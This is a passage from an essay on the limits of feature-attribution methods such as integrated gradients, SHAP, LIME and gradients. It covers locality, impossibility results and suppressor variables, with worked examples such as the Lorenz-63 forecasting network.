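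### Were these methods only meant to be local?

A natural defence of local surrogates is that a local explanation should describe only how the model behaves around one decision. Günther and colleagues answer a similar objection to their own work, that an explanation should give the reason for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that all practical methods also probe the model at other inputs, so the result depends on the model's behaviour there and should in turn rule out some of the ways the model might behave. They also think it is hard or even impossible to assess a method formally if every explanation is judged separately.

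The defence works for the tangent of the saturated network, which is meant to describe small changes and does so correctly. It doesn't exempt integrated gradients from the theorem, because the three models in the table behave differently right at the input. A better defence is that integrated gradients only divides up the difference in output from a baseline. This is consistent with the theorem, but a user who accepts it can't also treat the attributions as predictions of what a small change would do.

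Even for a tangent, "local" is too vague unless the size of the region is specified. Günther and colleagues discuss functions that stay close to a straight line but have tiny, steep wiggles. For example, x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is never more than 0.01 from the line x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Its gradient at one input is correct but gives almost no information about the overall trend. More generally, an explanation can be accurate at every tested input and still misrepresent the model elsewhere.

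According to their proofs, the gradient is informative if we know limits on both the slope and how fast it changes, but not if we know only a limit on the slope. A developer could supply this information with each explanation by stating a radius r around the input and a number δ such that the gradient changes by at most δ times the distance between any two points within that radius. The tangent's error is then at most ½δr² within the radius, but this bound doesn't apply beyond it.

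Using information from further away doesn't solve the problem either. SHAP values depend on the model's outputs over much of the input space, but Günther and colleagues prove that these values are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, with no limit on its depth. Knowing such a limit makes them informative.

### Starting from the question

Like Bilodeau and colleagues, several later researchers ask for a defined task. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, criticise defining an explanation by the algorithm that produces it, because nobody can then say what a wrong explanation would be. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it can improve a specified decision. They separate the improvement possible in theory from the improvement people achieve when given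 the explanation.

Another response is to give up one of the theorem's assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues instead learn a ranking of a language model's components. At each training step, their program picks a random number of components to keep, moves the others towards their values from a second prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the model better preserves its original answer.

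Arora and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, because adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores can't have a meaningful total. More importantly, the method directly optimises the user's chosen task, as Bilodeau and colleagues called for. But a method the theorem doesn't cover can still fail, so this one's results still need testing on the task.

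Agreement between attribution methods is not an adequate test of whether they capture causal effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler methods on features extracted from a model's activations. When the methods agreed, they were no more likely to match the measured effects of changing the features. The methods recovered the signal from inserted sentiment at rates well above chance, but they failed to locate deletions.

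### When the surrogate is exact

Someone may also want to use a surrogate to learn about the world instead of the model, but a network can forecast accurately and still have the wrong sensitivities. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose state circles irregularly around two lobes. The network's forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variance in new data. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate the true sensitivities and compare them with the network's. The two could differ most where the network forecast best. An accurate surrogate of this network would reproduce its incorrect sensitivities.

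Haufe and colleagues show that the problem remains even when the model is exactly linear and makes perfect predictions. Suppose a model predicts Y from two inputs, X₂, which is unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which always equals Y. Its slope with respect to X₂ is 1 everywhere, although X₂ on its own carries no information about Y. The model uses X₂ only to cancel its effect on X₁.

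If Y is 1 and X₂ is 0.3, then X₁ is 0.7. Changing only the number entered for X₂ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the model's output to 1.2, as the slope predicts. But if X₂ really rises to 0.5, X₁ falls to 0.5 and the output stays at 1.

Suppose, for example, that a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and that normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model may then use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can all give age a large weight. Similarly, a large weight on a protected attribute such as gender doesn't establish that the model discriminates, because the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from other inputs. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know how the inputs are related in the data, which the model's slopes don't show.
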